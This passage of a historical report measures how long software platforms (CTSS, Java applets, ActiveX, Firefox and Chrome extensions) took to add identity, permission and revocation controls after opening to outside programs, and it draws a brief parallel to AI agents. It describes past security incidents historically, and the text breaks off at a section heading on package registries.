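# Controls before capability? Identity, permissions and revocation in the history of software platforms, and what it suggests for AI agents

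## The question and how to measure it

A software platform is a system that lets outside programs run on it or act through it. A phone's operating system is a platform, since most apps come from companies other than the phone's maker. So is an online calendar that lets a scheduling service add appointments for a customer. Outside programs make a platform more useful, but a program that can read a calendar can also leak it, deliberately or by accident. Platform owners therefore need a way to know who is acting, limit what they may do, and take away their access.

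Platform owners can build controls over identity, permissions and revocation before they let outsiders in, or they can open the platform first and add the controls later. Which have they usually done, and how much time passed between the two steps? If older platforms are any guide, their history also offers some evidence on whether oversight of AI agents will come before or after their autonomy. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions through tools with limited human input, and their autonomy is how much they do without a person approving each step.

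### Terms

A *capability release* is the date outsiders can first use a given power of a platform, so one platform has many such dates. If a phone maker ships an update on 1 June that lets any app read the owner's contacts, 1 June is the release date for reading contacts, however old the phone is.

*Governance infrastructure* is the collective name for the technical means of control, of which there are four:

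- *Identity* is a reliable answer to the question of who wrote, runs or stands behind a program. An app store provides it by checking a developer's company registration before showing the company's name beside the app. A store that shows whatever name the developer typed does not.
- *Permissioning* limits a program to stated powers, and the platform enforces the limit whether or not the program behaves well. When a phone's owner refuses to share their location with a game, the game gets no coordinates.
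- *Revocation* withdraws an identity, a permission or a whole program after someone has granted or installed it. A bank does this when it cancels a lost card.
- *Monitoring* is a record of what programs do, kept where somebody can check it, such as the list in a phone's settings of apps that used the microphone this week.

Most of this vocabulary was in use by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, authorizing as granting access, and revoking as taking away existing access. The paper used "capability" for an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object, whereas in "capability release" the word means something a program can do.

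*Least privilege* is the rule that a program should get only the permissions its job requires. For example, a flashlight app needs access to the lamp but not to the address book. The rule is a standard for judging permissions and does not enforce anything by itself.

A *sandbox* is one way to enforce permissions. The platform runs the program without direct access to files, the network or hardware. To use any of these, the program must send a request to the platform, which refuses anything not on a list of allowed requests. Even a hostile program can do little damage in a good sandbox.

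*Code signing* lets a platform check where a program came from and whether it arrived intact, but not whether it is harmless. The publisher computes a short digital fingerprint of the finished program and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. The platform recomputes the fingerprint on arrival and checks the signature with a matching public key, which a certificate ties to the publisher's name. If even one byte has changed on the way, the check fails.

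A *token* is a credential used in place of a password, and it can carry limits and an expiry date. Suppose a scheduling service needs to see someone's calendar. If the owner gave it their account password, the service could open their mail as well. Instead, the calendar's operator can issue the service a token, a string of characters that is valid for perhaps an hour and for one *scope*, a named permission such as "read calendar". The service never receives the password, and the owner can cancel the token without changing the password. In the simplest designs, though, anyone who holds a token can use it, as with a ticket, so a stolen token works for the thief.

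### Why one control does not supply the others

Identity, permissions and revocation are separate controls, so a platform with good signing may still be weak on the other two. A program with a valid signature from a well-known company can, once running, delete every file its user can delete. A script on an unfamiliar web page may have no known author and still be unable to touch those files, because the browser confines it. Either program may be impossible to revoke. For example, if the signed one is an installer that a million people have copied to their own machines, the publisher cannot turn it off.

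Monitoring is also a separate control, since a platform can log everything a program does without preventing any of it, or confine a program well without logging its actions. Each control therefore needs its own date, because a platform can introduce one early and another years late.

### Lag, and the three dates of a control

The *lag* of a control is its date minus the release date of the matching capability. A lag of two years means that outsiders used the capability for two years without the control, and a negative lag means that the control came first. The control and the capability must match because a camera permission, for example, does not control access to contacts.

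A control also has more than one date. It becomes *available* when people can choose to use it, *default* when it is on unless someone turns it off, and *mandatory* when nobody can avoid it. For example, a hypothetical company opens an interface to outside programs in 2020, with one shared key for everybody. In 2021 it offers each user a separate key, so it can tell users apart and cut one off without affecting the rest. New accounts get these keys by default from 2023, and the company shuts off the shared key in 2025.

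| Date of the control | Year | Lag from the 2020 release |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 2021 | 1 year |
| Default | 2023 | 3 years |
| Mandatory | 2025 | 5 years |

An admirer of this company would quote the one-year lag and a critic would quote the five-year lag, and both figures are correct. The four years between the first date and the last are a *retrofit*, the addition of a control after programs and users already depend on its absence. If the company had never shut off the shared key, we could give only a minimum for the third lag, which would be six years at the end of 2026 and would keep growing.

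Lag measures only calendar time, so it doesn't reflect how many people were exposed while the control was missing or whether the control worked once it was introduced.

### An early case: passwords at MIT

Measuring even a simple lag requires care, as the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) shows. Large computers around 1960 ran jobs in batches, one after another, and a programmer might wait hours to learn of a single mistake. CTSS switched the processor between several people at typewriter terminals quickly enough for each to work as though alone. Fernando Corbató's group at MIT's Computation Center first demonstrated it in November 1961.

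The group thought about confining programs from the start. Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962), in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, warned that users' programs might interfere with one another or with the supervisor, the program that ran the machine. On the first computer they kept only one user's program in memory at a time. Its successor, an IBM 7090, had a special mode, in effect a sandbox, that held a user's program to its own part of memory and trapped any attempt to operate input or output equipment directly. Identity controls were far weaker. A user logged in with a problem number and a programmer number, and the system did not check that the numbers belonged to the person typing them.

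Passwords, usually said to have closed that hole at once, must have arrived between May 1963 and June 1964. *The Compatible Time-Sharing System* (Corbato, Daggett and colleagues, 1963), a manual that went to press in May 1963, still described a login with two numbers, and mentioned a "private code" as something users might need in future. Its sample session, from 27 May 1963, has no password. *The MAC System* (Fano, 1964) reproduced a session of 9 June 1964 on a second copy of CTSS, at the MIT laboratory Project MAC. The computer prompted Fano for a password, and the terminal disconnected its printing mechanism while he typed. These documents do not fit the dates in *How we got here* (Haidar, 2026), which puts the password in 1961 and the first theft of passwords within a year.

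By then users kept their work on a shared disk, and personal passwords were meant to keep those files private, according to MIT News' *MIT professor emeritus Fernando “Corby” Corbató, computing pioneer, dies*. Passwords established whose files were whose. The question of who else could open them arose when people wanted to share files with colleagues. Robert Daley, who wrote the file system, recalled in Walden and Van Vleck's anniversary volume, *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (2011), that the group had given each user a private machine "too perfectly" and had to add access control once sharing began.

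The same volume includes the thief's own account. Allan Scherr was a doctoral student whose simulations needed many hours of computing, but he was allowed only about four hours a semester. Because his research involved measuring CTSS, he could modify the operating system, and he added an instruction that reset his recorded usage to zero whenever he liked. Then the staff removed his measurement code and revoked his right to change the system, so he looked for another way to get computing time. All the passwords were in one file, and anyone could request a printout of a file by submitting a punched card with an account number and the file name. Scherr submitted a card late one Friday night and collected the password list from a filing cabinet early on Saturday morning.

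CTSS had no passwords until at least spring 1963, so Scherr's memory of losing his access in spring 1962 cannot be right if the theft came soon after. He finished his simulations in May 1965, so the printout dates from between mid-1963 and May 1965.

The episode involved all four controls. Revocation worked in that Scherr lost the privilege, but he could still use the print queue, which had no effective permission check. With the password list he could log in as any user, so a correct password no longer established identity. Monitoring nearly ended the scheme. A printer in the machine room recorded each login, and one night Daley noticed an entry for somebody he knew was not there. The intruder was probably one of two other students Scherr had told about the method.

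CTSS was slower still to let people replace a password. In October 1965, Spall (1965), in *Proposed changes to LOGIN and LOGOUT*, proposed a new command for this that only the user and the administrator could use, and also described keeping all accounting information in one place as a security problem. The following year, an administrator accidentally swapped the password file with the message of the day, and everyone who logged in saw everyone's password. According to Van Vleck (2025), in *The IBM 7094 and CTSS*, a user named Bill Mathews stopped the leak by deliberately crashing the machine with an instruction that froze the processor until an operator reset it. The hardware could not block that instruction, and the only protection had been to ask people not to use it. Van Vleck then spent several hours on a Friday evening changing passwords.

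The lags depend on what counts as the capability release. Van Vleck dates limited service to MIT users from May 1963, which fits the definition better than the famous date of November 1961, when the system was demonstrated but few people could use it.

| Control | When it existed | Lag from the November 1961 demonstration | Lag from service in May 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware confinement of programs | By May 1962 | 6 months at most | At least 12 months early |
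| Password at login | Between 27 May 1963 and 9 June 1964 | 18 to 31 months | 0 to 13 months |
| Command to change a password | After 27 October 1965 | More than 47 months | More than 29 months |

Measured from the later starting date, CTSS confined programs before release and was at most about a year late in checking who its users were, but its passwords look seriously overdue if we measure from the earlier date. The choice of date changes the lag by more than a year, and it can matter as much for later platforms, which had private previews and staged launches. The figures also make passwords look more effective than they were, because a student had the whole list for some part of the first two years after passwords were introduced. Nor does the lag measure how many people were exposed. Project MAC's machine allowed 24 active terminals at once in 1964, so a year's lag there put far fewer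 people at risk than a week's lag on a popular phone.

### The choice of cases

This report compares downloaded web programs, browser extensions and package registries (public stores of reusable code), cloud accounts, web services that act for their users, and phone app stores. On each of these platforms, outside programs gained power over other people's data, devices or accounts, and the owners or their critics left enough dated documents to calculate a lag. The sample is not random, because few documents exist about platforms that nobody used or controls that were ready on the first day and worked.

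Famous failures are over-represented as a result. CTSS, for example, had early and sound memory protection, which is rarely mentioned outside histories of operating systems, but the press was still writing about its stolen passwords long afterward. Gizmodo's *The World's First Computer Password* retells both the theft and the 1966 leak. CRN's *Fernando Corbató, Early Operating System Pioneer And Password Inventor, Dies At 93* conflates the two and blames Scherr for the leak, which was an administrator's mistake. Long lags among well-known platforms are therefore weak evidence of how long lags usually are, though each can still show how a particular gap opened and what it took to close it.

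## Downloaded web programs, 1995 to 2004: Java applets and ActiveX

Early web pages consisted of text, pictures and links. From 1995 a page could also run a program on the visitor's computer, such as a game or a chat window, so opening a page could mean running a stranger's code. Sun Microsystems, which popularized the idea with its Java language, began with permissions, limiting what any program could do regardless of who had written it. Microsoft followed about a year later with ActiveX, which began with identity. Its main safeguard told visitors who had written a program but did not limit what the program could do.

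### The Java sandbox

Sun released Java in mid-1995 inside its own web browser, HotJava, and Netscape built Java into version 2.0 of Navigator, then the leading browser. *Applets* are small Java programs that run inside a web page. In *HotJava*, an account of the browser's security, Sun called importing and running code from a network "an open invitation to security problems" and described several layers of defence.

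*Java Security*, by the Princeton researchers Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), examined the Netscape and HotJava browsers. Netscape's sandbox had two main rules. An applet could not read or write files on the user's disk, and it could open network connections only to the server it came from. A game could therefore download its next level from its own server, but it could not open the player's letters. HotJava was more lenient. It asked the user about most attempts to open a file, and it let applets read a few folders without asking.

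An applet arrived as bytecode, instructions for an imaginary computer that Java software in the browser simulated. Before the bytecode ran, a component called the verifier checked it for forbidden operations, such as making up a memory address. The browser also labelled the applet as code from the network. When an applet tried to open a file or a connection, Java's libraries called a security manager, which typically checked the chain of calls behind the request to see whether downloaded code had started it. If the programmers who wrote the libraries forgot to include that call somewhere, the applet got access.

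Dean and colleagues found holes in several of these parts. One was in the rule about connections, which relied on the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The browser looked up the addresses of the applet's home server and of the server it wanted to reach, and allowed the connection if the two lists shared an address. But whoever runs the DNS server for a domain can make up its answers. An attacker could list a company's internal mail server and the applet's home server under one name, and an applet running behind the company's firewall could then connect to the mail server. The researchers built such an applet and used an old flaw in a mail program to run commands of their choice.

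Another flaw let an applet create its own class loader, the component that decides which piece of code a name refers to. The applet could then make one name mean different things in two parts of a program, which let it bypass the rules separating it from the rest of Java and change any variable, including the security manager's. This attack reopened the DNS hole that Sun and Netscape had already patched. Java also kept no audit trail, so a victim could not reconstruct an attack.

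These flaws were serious, but they were mostly failures to enforce sensible rules, and programmers could fix many of them without changing the rules. Another complaint was that the rules prevented too many useful programs. For example, a game could not save its high scores. Java 1.1 therefore introduced signed applets in 1997. If the user trusted the signer, the applet ran outside the sandbox with the same powers as an ordinary installed program. *Politeness Pays as Secure Java Asks for Privileges* (1996) had already described finer permissions planned for Navigator 4.0, which would let a game open its high-score file but not a bank statement. In 1998, Java 1.2 let users and administrators grant individual permissions, such as reading one folder, based on an applet's signer and origin.

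### How Authenticode worked

Internet Explorer 3.0, which Microsoft released in August 1996, could download an ActiveX program along with a web page and install it automatically. Microsoft called these programs "controls", but the name is unrelated to controls such as permissions or revocation.

The safeguard was Authenticode, a form of code signing that Microsoft (1996) announced on 7 August together with VeriSign, a company that sold digital certificates. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Authenticode* (1996) set out the procedure:

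1. The publisher's computer generated the secret and public keys.
2. The publisher applied to VeriSign for a certificate, which cost $20 a year for an individual and $400 for a company, and pledged not to sign malicious code.
3. VeriSign checked the applicant's identity. For companies it normally used the business register of Dun & Bradstreet, and it also looked up the firm's financial stress rating. The certificate came within three to five business days.
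4. The publisher signed the finished program and put the signature into its file together with the certificate.
5. When a visitor downloaded the file, Internet Explorer decrypted the fingerprint with the public key, computed a fresh one and compared the two. If they differed, it displayed a warning.

This procedure did not require anyone to examine the program itself, so VeriSign had better information about whether a company could pay its bills than about whether its software was safe.

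If the signature was valid, the browser showed the visitor a certificate with the publisher's name, and the visitor decided whether to go ahead. The visitor could also accept everything from that publisher in future. At the default security level, "high", the browser refused unsigned programs. At "medium" it warned the user but let them continue, and at "none" it ran unsigned programs silently. The journalist Garfinkel wrote in *Deadly Controls* that signed programs ran without a warning and unsigned ones produced one. That would fit a browser set to "medium" whose owner had already accepted the publishers, but not the default that Microsoft documented.

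Once the visitor accepted, ActiveX placed no further limits on the program. Most ActiveX programs were machine code that ran directly on the processor, and Windows gave them whatever access the user had, which on Windows 95 meant the entire computer. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, the browser checked the signature only at download and treated anything already on the disk as safe.

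Microsoft gave ActiveX controls full powers deliberately. It sandboxed Java applets in the same browser and called sandboxing the right approach in many cases, but it argued that richer programs needed more access than a sandbox allowed. It also compared signatures to the shrink-wrap on software in shops. The comparison is fair up to a point, since a program bought in a box also had full powers. But any web page could offer a new program to every visitor within seconds of their arrival, which shops did not do.

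CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000) raised a more basic objection. People should decide whether to install software based on what it can do, but ActiveX made them decide based on its presumed source. The signer might be no better than the user at judging whether a program was safe. Four years after the launch, there was still no way to restrict an ActiveX program's privileges from outside the program.

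### Exploder and the Quicken transfer

Fred McLain, a Seattle-area programmer, posted an ActiveX program called Exploder on 17 June 1996 to demonstrate the danger. It waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and, on computers with suitable power management, turned off the machine. Microsoft announced Authenticode seven weeks later, so people testing early versions of the browser had ActiveX without signatures for at least that long. On 23 August McLain signed Exploder with a $20 individual certificate, according to Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996).

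Authenticode worked as designed. It showed visitors that Exploder came from McLain, and if they accepted the program, it turned off their computers. Microsoft replied that users who considered Exploder malicious now knew whom to contact and could, in extreme cases, take action against McLain. VeriSign asked him to remove the program because he had broken his pledge. When he refused, VeriSign revoked his certificate, the first it had revoked without the holder's permission.

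The cancellation had little effect at first, because Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check whether a certificate was still valid. McLain took Exploder down after talking to his lawyers, but Garfinkel put a copy on his own site, still with McLain's signature. Microsoft soon released version 3.0.1, which, according to O'Reilly, checked for revoked certificates if the user's security settings called for it.

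Defenders of ActiveX considered the episode a success because the signer of a hostile program had been identified and had lost his certificate. Critics answered that McLain had wanted people to notice. He suggested a nastier version, a three-dimensional Minesweeper that quietly searched the disk for confidential documents and sent them abroad. Its victims might never learn of the theft, and if they did, they would have to work out which program was responsible. Most PC operating systems offered no easy way to audit what an ActiveX program had done. Authenticode could identify a program's signer, but accountability also required monitoring, which it did not provide.

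The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, staged a second demonstration on television on 28 January 1997. German online banking required a PIN and a one-time transaction number for each submission, but the club's ActiveX program could get a transfer authorized without stealing either. *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* (Weber-Wulff, 1997) summarized a newspaper's account of how the program worked. It looked for the finance software Quicken and added a transfer to the list of pending payments. When the victim next sent the list to the bank, they entered a valid PIN and transaction number, which authorized the whole batch, including the thief's payment. The bank's identity check was sound, but it could not stop a fraudulent transfer once another program could write to the list.

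This program had no signature. *American Banker*, in *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag*, reported that it could arrive without the user's knowledge, but that would have required the browser setting Microsoft told people never to use. Microsoft's Brad Silverberg pointed out that the browser would have refused the program at its default setting. Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, replied that people might lower the setting for one download and forget to restore it, and that attackers could obtain or steal a signing key. Chaos Computer Club's *Die Datenschleuder* (1997) reprinted the exchange and complained that the broadcast had blamed Quicken and never mentioned ActiveX. The magazine said that Java had bugs but ActiveX was a "bug by design", because Java at least had a concept for confining programs, however leaky, which ActiveX lacked.

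So the Quicken demonstration is weaker evidence against signatures than Exploder, which was signed, but it better shows how much harm an unconfined program can do.

### Revoking programs and certificates

Revoking a certificate to stop one bad program also affects everything else the publisher signed with the same key. It makes little sense when an honest publisher has made a mistake. The CERT Coordination Center considered such mistakes a greater danger than hostile programs like Exploder. If a reputable company signed a program with a security flaw and later fixed it, the old version still carried a valid signature. An attacker's web page could then offer that version to visitors who trusted the company.

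Microsoft's remedy was the *kill bit*, a setting that blocks one ActiveX program on one computer. Each program has an identification number, and Internet Explorer will not load the program if the Windows registry, a database of settings, contains a particular value beside that number. The earliest documented use is in Microsoft's *Patch Available for "scriptlet.typelib/Eyedog" Vulnerability* (1999), a bulletin published on 31 August. The patch set the kill bit for Eyedog, a part of Windows' own diagnostic software that its developers had wrongly marked as safe for web pages to use. A hostile page could use Eyedog to read details of the machine, and Eyedog had another flaw that left it open to attack.

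The CERT Coordination Center wrote that no security-zone setting could override the block, but Microsoft's *How to stop an ActiveX control from running in Internet Explorer* names an option that does. The block also worked only on computers whose owners had installed the patch or edited the registry themselves.

Certificate revocation failed more badly in 2001. On 29 and 30 January VeriSign issued two certificates of the more expensive, commercial class in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there. In 1996 the companies had promised that VeriSign's checks would remove "any worry" about impostors. VeriSign told Microsoft in mid-March, and Microsoft told the public on 22 March in *Erroneous VeriSign-Issued Digital Certificates Pose Spoofing Hazard* (2001).

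VeriSign had revoked both certificates and put them on its revocation list, but browsers could not find the list because VeriSign's code-signing certificates left out the field that should have given its download address. This is hard to reconcile with O'Reilly's description of working checks in version 3.0.1, unless the arrangement had changed in between. In 1996, Microsoft had promised that users would be warned about a revoked certificate.

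The one remaining safeguard was that Internet Explorer recorded trust for each certificate separately, so even a user who had chosen to trust Microsoft would see a new prompt before a program signed with a false certificate ran. But the prompt would say that the program came from Microsoft. Microsoft advised people without the repair to check the certificate's date, because it had received no real certificates on those two days.

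The repair put a copy of the list on each computer, made Windows check it, and turned on revocation checking for software publishers in Internet Explorer. Microsoft produced it for every version of Windows since 1995, including ones it no longer supported. But upgrading to any version of Windows or Internet Explorer then on sale switched the repair off, and the user had to reinstall it.

### The defaults of 2004

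By 2004 many people had browser add-ons they did not know about, some of which they could find only by searching the registry. In August Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a large free update. Andersen and Abella (2004), in *Part 5*, described its changes to browsing. Internet Explorer blocked ActiveX programs with missing or invalid signatures by default. Microsoft had said much the same of version 3.0 eight years earlier. The bigger change was that a web page could no longer immediately show visitors a prompt to install a signed program. Instead, a thin strip called the Information Bar appeared, and the visitor had to click on it to get the prompt. People could also permanently block a publisher, whereas earlier prompts had only let them permanently trust one. A new window listed their add-ons and let them disable each one.

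Many websites relied on the behaviour that these restrictions changed, and a member of the browser team warned in Microsoft's *IE in XP SP2 (Part 3)* that some of them would break. The update also did not limit what an ActiveX program could do once the user had accepted it. Unwanted installations continued, and Ben Edelman argued in *How VeriSign Could Stop Drive-By Downloads* (2005) that VeriSign could prevent many of them by revoking the certificates used to sign the programs.

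Sun and Microsoft each had one control ready at release and lacked another:

| Control | Platform | When it existed | Lag from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Java | 1995 | None |
| Signed applets | Java | 1997 | About 2 years |
| Individual permissions | Java | 1998 | About 3 years |
| Signed programs | ActiveX | August 1996 | None, but at least 7 weeks for testers |
| Blocking of one program | ActiveX | By August 1999 | 3 years at most |
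| Revocation list that the browser could find | ActiveX | March 2001, possibly also in late 1996 | Up to 4 years and 7 months |
| Limits on an accepted machine-code program | ActiveX | Not by August 2004 | More than 8 years |

Sun's gap was easier to close than Microsoft's. Applets written for the strict sandbox still worked after Java offered extra permissions, because they didn't need the additional access. ActiveX programs had full access from the start, so any later limit could break the ones that used it. Browser extensions later posed the same problem because they also began with broad powers.

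## Browser extensions and package registries, 2004 to 2026

Browser extensions are small programs that add functions to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or filling in passwords. Packages are ready-made code that programmers fetch from registries and build into their own software. People install an extension or a package once, often because it is popular. Its author can then send out new versions, and people extend to each one the trust they gave the first. The same pattern appears in marketplaces of skills for AI agents.

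Suppose 100,000 people install an extension that translates web pages, and allow it to read every page they visit. Three years later, a thief gets into the developer's account and publishes a version that also copies passwords. All 100,000 browsers install the update overnight without requesting approval, because the extension already had permission to read pages. Packages spread in a similar way. Most rely on other packages, and projects commonly accept any recent version, so a routine rebuild can bring in new code from an author the programmer has never heard of.

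Safety therefore depends on what a program may do and on who can publish its updates. Firefox at first put no limits on extensions. Chrome limited them from the start, but Google was slow to protect developers' accounts. The package registries were weak both at limiting what packages could do and at controlling who could publish updates.

### Firefox: full powers first

Mozilla, a non-profit organisation, released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. Extensions ran as part of the browser, with all the user's permissions. They could open and delete files, read saved passwords and start other programs. A legitimate extension with a bug could be as dangerous as a malicious one, because a hostile web page could exploit the bug to gain those permissions.

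Barth, Felt and colleagues (2010), in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, examined how much of this access 25 popular extensions needed. They found that 22 (88%) needed less than the full set of privileges. But 19 (76%) used interfaces that were more powerful than their task required, which made the excess access hard to remove. An interface is a set of commands through which an extension sends requests to the browser. If the only command for saving a setting can also overwrite any file on the disk, the browser cannot block the overwriting without also preventing the extension from saving settings. Mozilla would have needed narrower commands as well as a list of permissions.

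Mozilla relied on reviewers, who tested the extensions in its store and read their code. Toolness (2009), a blog on the development of a safer system called Jetpack, explained that a meaningful review of such powerful code took a lot of security knowledge and did not scale. Reviewers could also miss attacks spread across several extensions. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016) showed that Firefox extensions could call one another's functions. A malicious extension could use one extension to download a program and another to run it, without containing a suspicious command itself. Nine of the ten most popular extensions had flaws that allowed this kind of misuse. In a single trial, a harmless test extension built for the study, which abused the popular NoScript extension, passed Mozilla's review.

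Jetpack was an optional development kit that restricted what extensions could access and isolated them better. *Securing Legacy Firefox Extensions with SENTINEL* (Onarlioglu, Battal and colleagues, 2013) found it in only 3.4% of the top 1,000 extensions. Buyukkayhan and colleagues reported that it was in 12% of the top 2,000 by October 2014. Developers had to rewrite their extensions to adopt the kit, which also lacked some functions they wanted.

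### Signing and the end of the old system

Mozilla could already disable a bad extension remotely by adding it to a blocklist, but only after somebody had found it. Most of these extensions came from outside Mozilla's store. Some changed people's search settings or inserted advertisements, and their developers had learned to make them harder to find and block. In February 2015, Mozilla's *Introducing Extension Signing* announced that Firefox would soon accept only extensions that Mozilla had signed.

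Developers could still distribute extensions from their own sites, but they had to send every file to Mozilla first. An automated check would approve most of them, and a person could review those that failed. Unlike an Authenticode signature, Mozilla's signature meant that the file had passed at least some inspection. The normal version of Firefox would have no setting to turn off the requirement, because a malicious installer could have changed that setting too. Developers could use special versions for testing.

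Mozilla repeatedly delayed removing the temporary override. In August 2015 it planned the removal for Firefox 42, due that November. Signing became the default in Firefox 43, in December, but Mozilla's *Add-on Signing Update* (2016) postponed the removal to version 46 to give developers more time. Mozilla's public timetable, *Add-ons/Extension Signing*, then moved it to version 47 and possibly 48. According to the *Firefox Release Notes* (2016), unsigned add-ons stopped loading in version 48, on 2 August 2016.

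The comments under the January 2016 announcement give some idea of the problems for developers and users. One developer had waited three months for a review. In that time Firefox had begun to block the extension by default, and most of its Firefox users had left. Another developer, with 120,000 active users, had moved from 55th to 35th place in the queue in eight days. A company objected to sending Mozilla the code of add-ons that it used only internally. Several people complained that Firefox had disabled their antivirus add-on. People who comment on such posts mostly have a grievance, but Mozilla also acknowledged that a full review could take weeks or months.

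Mozilla's *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* (August 2015) announced that Firefox would drop its old extension system in favour of WebExtensions, which resembled Chrome's system and included permissions. Mozilla did this partly for security, but also because old extensions could access any part of Firefox, which made it hard to change the browser without breaking them. Some edited Firefox's own code by finding and replacing text, and failed when a Mozilla programmer changed the formatting. The old extensions also hindered Mozilla's plan to run web pages in separate processes, which would make the browser faster and safer.

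Mozilla admitted that developers could not yet rebuild many existing extensions with the new interfaces. One extension that had to move was HTTPS Everywhere, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which made browsers use encrypted connections where possible. Hoffman-Andrews (2015), in *Mozilla moving to new WebExtensions API*, suggested starting from its Chrome version instead of the existing Firefox one, and thought that one component would probably need extra functions from Mozilla. Other developers had no Chrome version to start from. Firefox 57 stopped running the old extensions in November 2017, thirteen years after Firefox 1.0.

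### Chrome: permissions from the first day

Google opened Chrome to extensions in December 2009, using the design that Barth and colleagues had proposed. Every extension came with a *manifest*, a file listing the websites and browser functions it needed, and Chrome blocked its access to anything else. Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2009) gave the example of Gmail Checker, whose manifest listed Gmail, so an attacker who took over the extension could not use it to reach the victim's bank.

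Chrome also split each extension into two parts that communicated by messages. The content script could read and change web pages but had few other powers. The other part held most of the permissions but did not interact with web pages directly. Chrome kept the content script's variables separate from the page's, so that a hostile page could not tamper with them.

*An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) examined 50 popular and 50 randomly chosen extensions and found 70 security flaws in 40 of them. In 27 extensions, an attacker could take over the privileged part. Permissions limited the damage in more than half of these, but 12 of the 27 had access to every website, so the permissions declared in their manifests protected users much less.

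The researchers also found that 31 of the 100 extensions had at least one flaw because developers had neglected one of two simple, optional precautions, such as using an encrypted connection where one was available. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended that Chrome ban the unsafe practices. Partly because of their work, Google required extensions that used new features from Chrome 18 to follow a stricter policy on scripts.

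These measures protected users from honest developers' mistakes. Malicious extensions were a harder problem because, as the Chrome team acknowledged at launch, some well-intentioned extensions do exactly what a malicious one would do. A password manager, for example, records passwords and sends them to a server. To protect users from malicious developers, Google relied on an extension's reputation in its store and on removing bad extensions once someone discovered them. For *Security Analysis of Browser Extension Concepts*, Knuth (2012) wrote a Chrome extension that logged everything a person typed into open web pages, which showed how little the permission system helped.

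Extensions commonly had access to all websites. Slashdot's *A Third of All Chrome Extensions Request Access To User Data* reported on a 2019 survey. Many of those extensions needed this access, since a translator or password manager has to work on sites its developer has never seen. In *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default* (2018), Google conceded that such access had led to a broad range of misuse. In October 2018, almost nine years after Chrome began running extensions, Chrome 70 let users restrict an extension to a list of sites or make it wait for a click before it read a page.

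### Sold and hijacked extensions

Each Chrome extension's ID was a public key, so nobody without the matching secret key could publish under the same ID (Boodman 2010, *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*). This prevents impostors from replacing a popular extension with their own, but it does not prevent the developer from selling the extension or a thief from taking over the developer's account. In 2014, for example, Google removed an extension called Add to Feedly, whose new owner had used an update to insert advertisements.

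In 2017, attackers used phishing emails to take over extension developers' accounts and sent malicious updates to tens of millions of users, according to The Hacker News (2018), a security news site. Google responded in October 2018 by announcing that developers would have to use two-step login from 2019. For stronger protection, it recommended its Advanced Protection Program, which required a physical security key. It also banned deliberately unreadable code, which it had found in more than 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions it blocked.

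An employee of Cyberhaven, a data security company, was using that program when he received an email on 24 December 2024 that appeared to come from Google. It warned that the company's extension might be removed from the store. The link led to a genuine Google page, where he approved an application called "Privacy Policy Extension". According to Cyberhaven (2024), he saw no request for a second factor, and the attacker never learned his password. Protecting his login did not help because his approval let the attacker's application publish extensions on his behalf.

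The attacker copied the real extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result, which passed Google's review. The new version fetched a list of target websites from the attacker's server. When someone visited Facebook, the extension collected their access token, cookies and advertising account details and sent them to the attacker. It also watched for QR codes, probably to get past Facebook's two-factor authentication. Cyberhaven noticed the attack late on 25 December and removed the package within an hour. It was one of many victims, and SOCRadar, a security firm, counted at least 36 hijacked extensions with about 2.6 million users in total.

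*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) points out that a hijacked update can use only the permissions the extension already has. This limit would have restricted an attacker who hijacked Gmail Checker, but it does little to protect users of an extension that can read every site.

### The dispute over Manifest V3

Google announced Manifest V3, the third version of the manifest, in the same October 2018 post. One of its goals was to replace broad powers with narrower ones, and the most contested change affected ad blockers. Under the previous version, an ad blocker could make Chrome pause each request for a picture or script, inspect the request with its own code and decide whether to let it through. Under Manifest V3, the ad blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking. The ad blocker can work without seeing which sites a person visits.

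Raymond Hill, the developer of uBlock Origin, objected in January 2019 that this would cripple his extension. Google's draft allowed 30,000 rules, but one popular ad-blocking list needed more. A fixed list of rules also could not reproduce some decisions uBlock Origin made as a page loaded. Critics also noted that Google earns most of its money from advertising. Google replied that people should not have to give an extension access to all their traffic just to block ads, and that 42% of the malicious extensions it had found since January 2018 used the old interface. It also raised the planned limit to 150,000 rules.

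Google's argument works for honest ad blockers, which do need less access under the new system, but it is much weaker for malicious extensions. Manifest V3 stopped most extensions from blocking requests in this way, but an extension with the right permissions can still watch them. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* treats theft by watching requests as a continuing threat, and the Cyberhaven attacker did not need to block anything. Mozilla adopted most of Manifest V3 for Firefox but kept the old blocking interface.

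Developers could use Manifest V3 from January 2021, and Google finished disabling older extensions in Chrome in July 2025. It was a long retrofit even for a platform that had started with permissions:

| Control | Browser | When it existed | Lag from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional kit with restricted powers | Firefox | By 2012 | 8 years at most |
| Signing by Mozilla, default | Firefox | December 2015 | 11 years |
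| Signing by Mozilla, mandatory | Firefox | August 2016 | Nearly 12 years |
| Declared permissions, mandatory | Firefox | November 2017 | 13 years |
| Declared permissions, mandatory | Chrome | December 2009 | None |
| User's choice of sites for each extension | Chrome | October 2018 | Nearly 9 years |
| Manifest V3, mandatory | Chrome | July 2025 | More than 15 years |

### Package registries: who may publish

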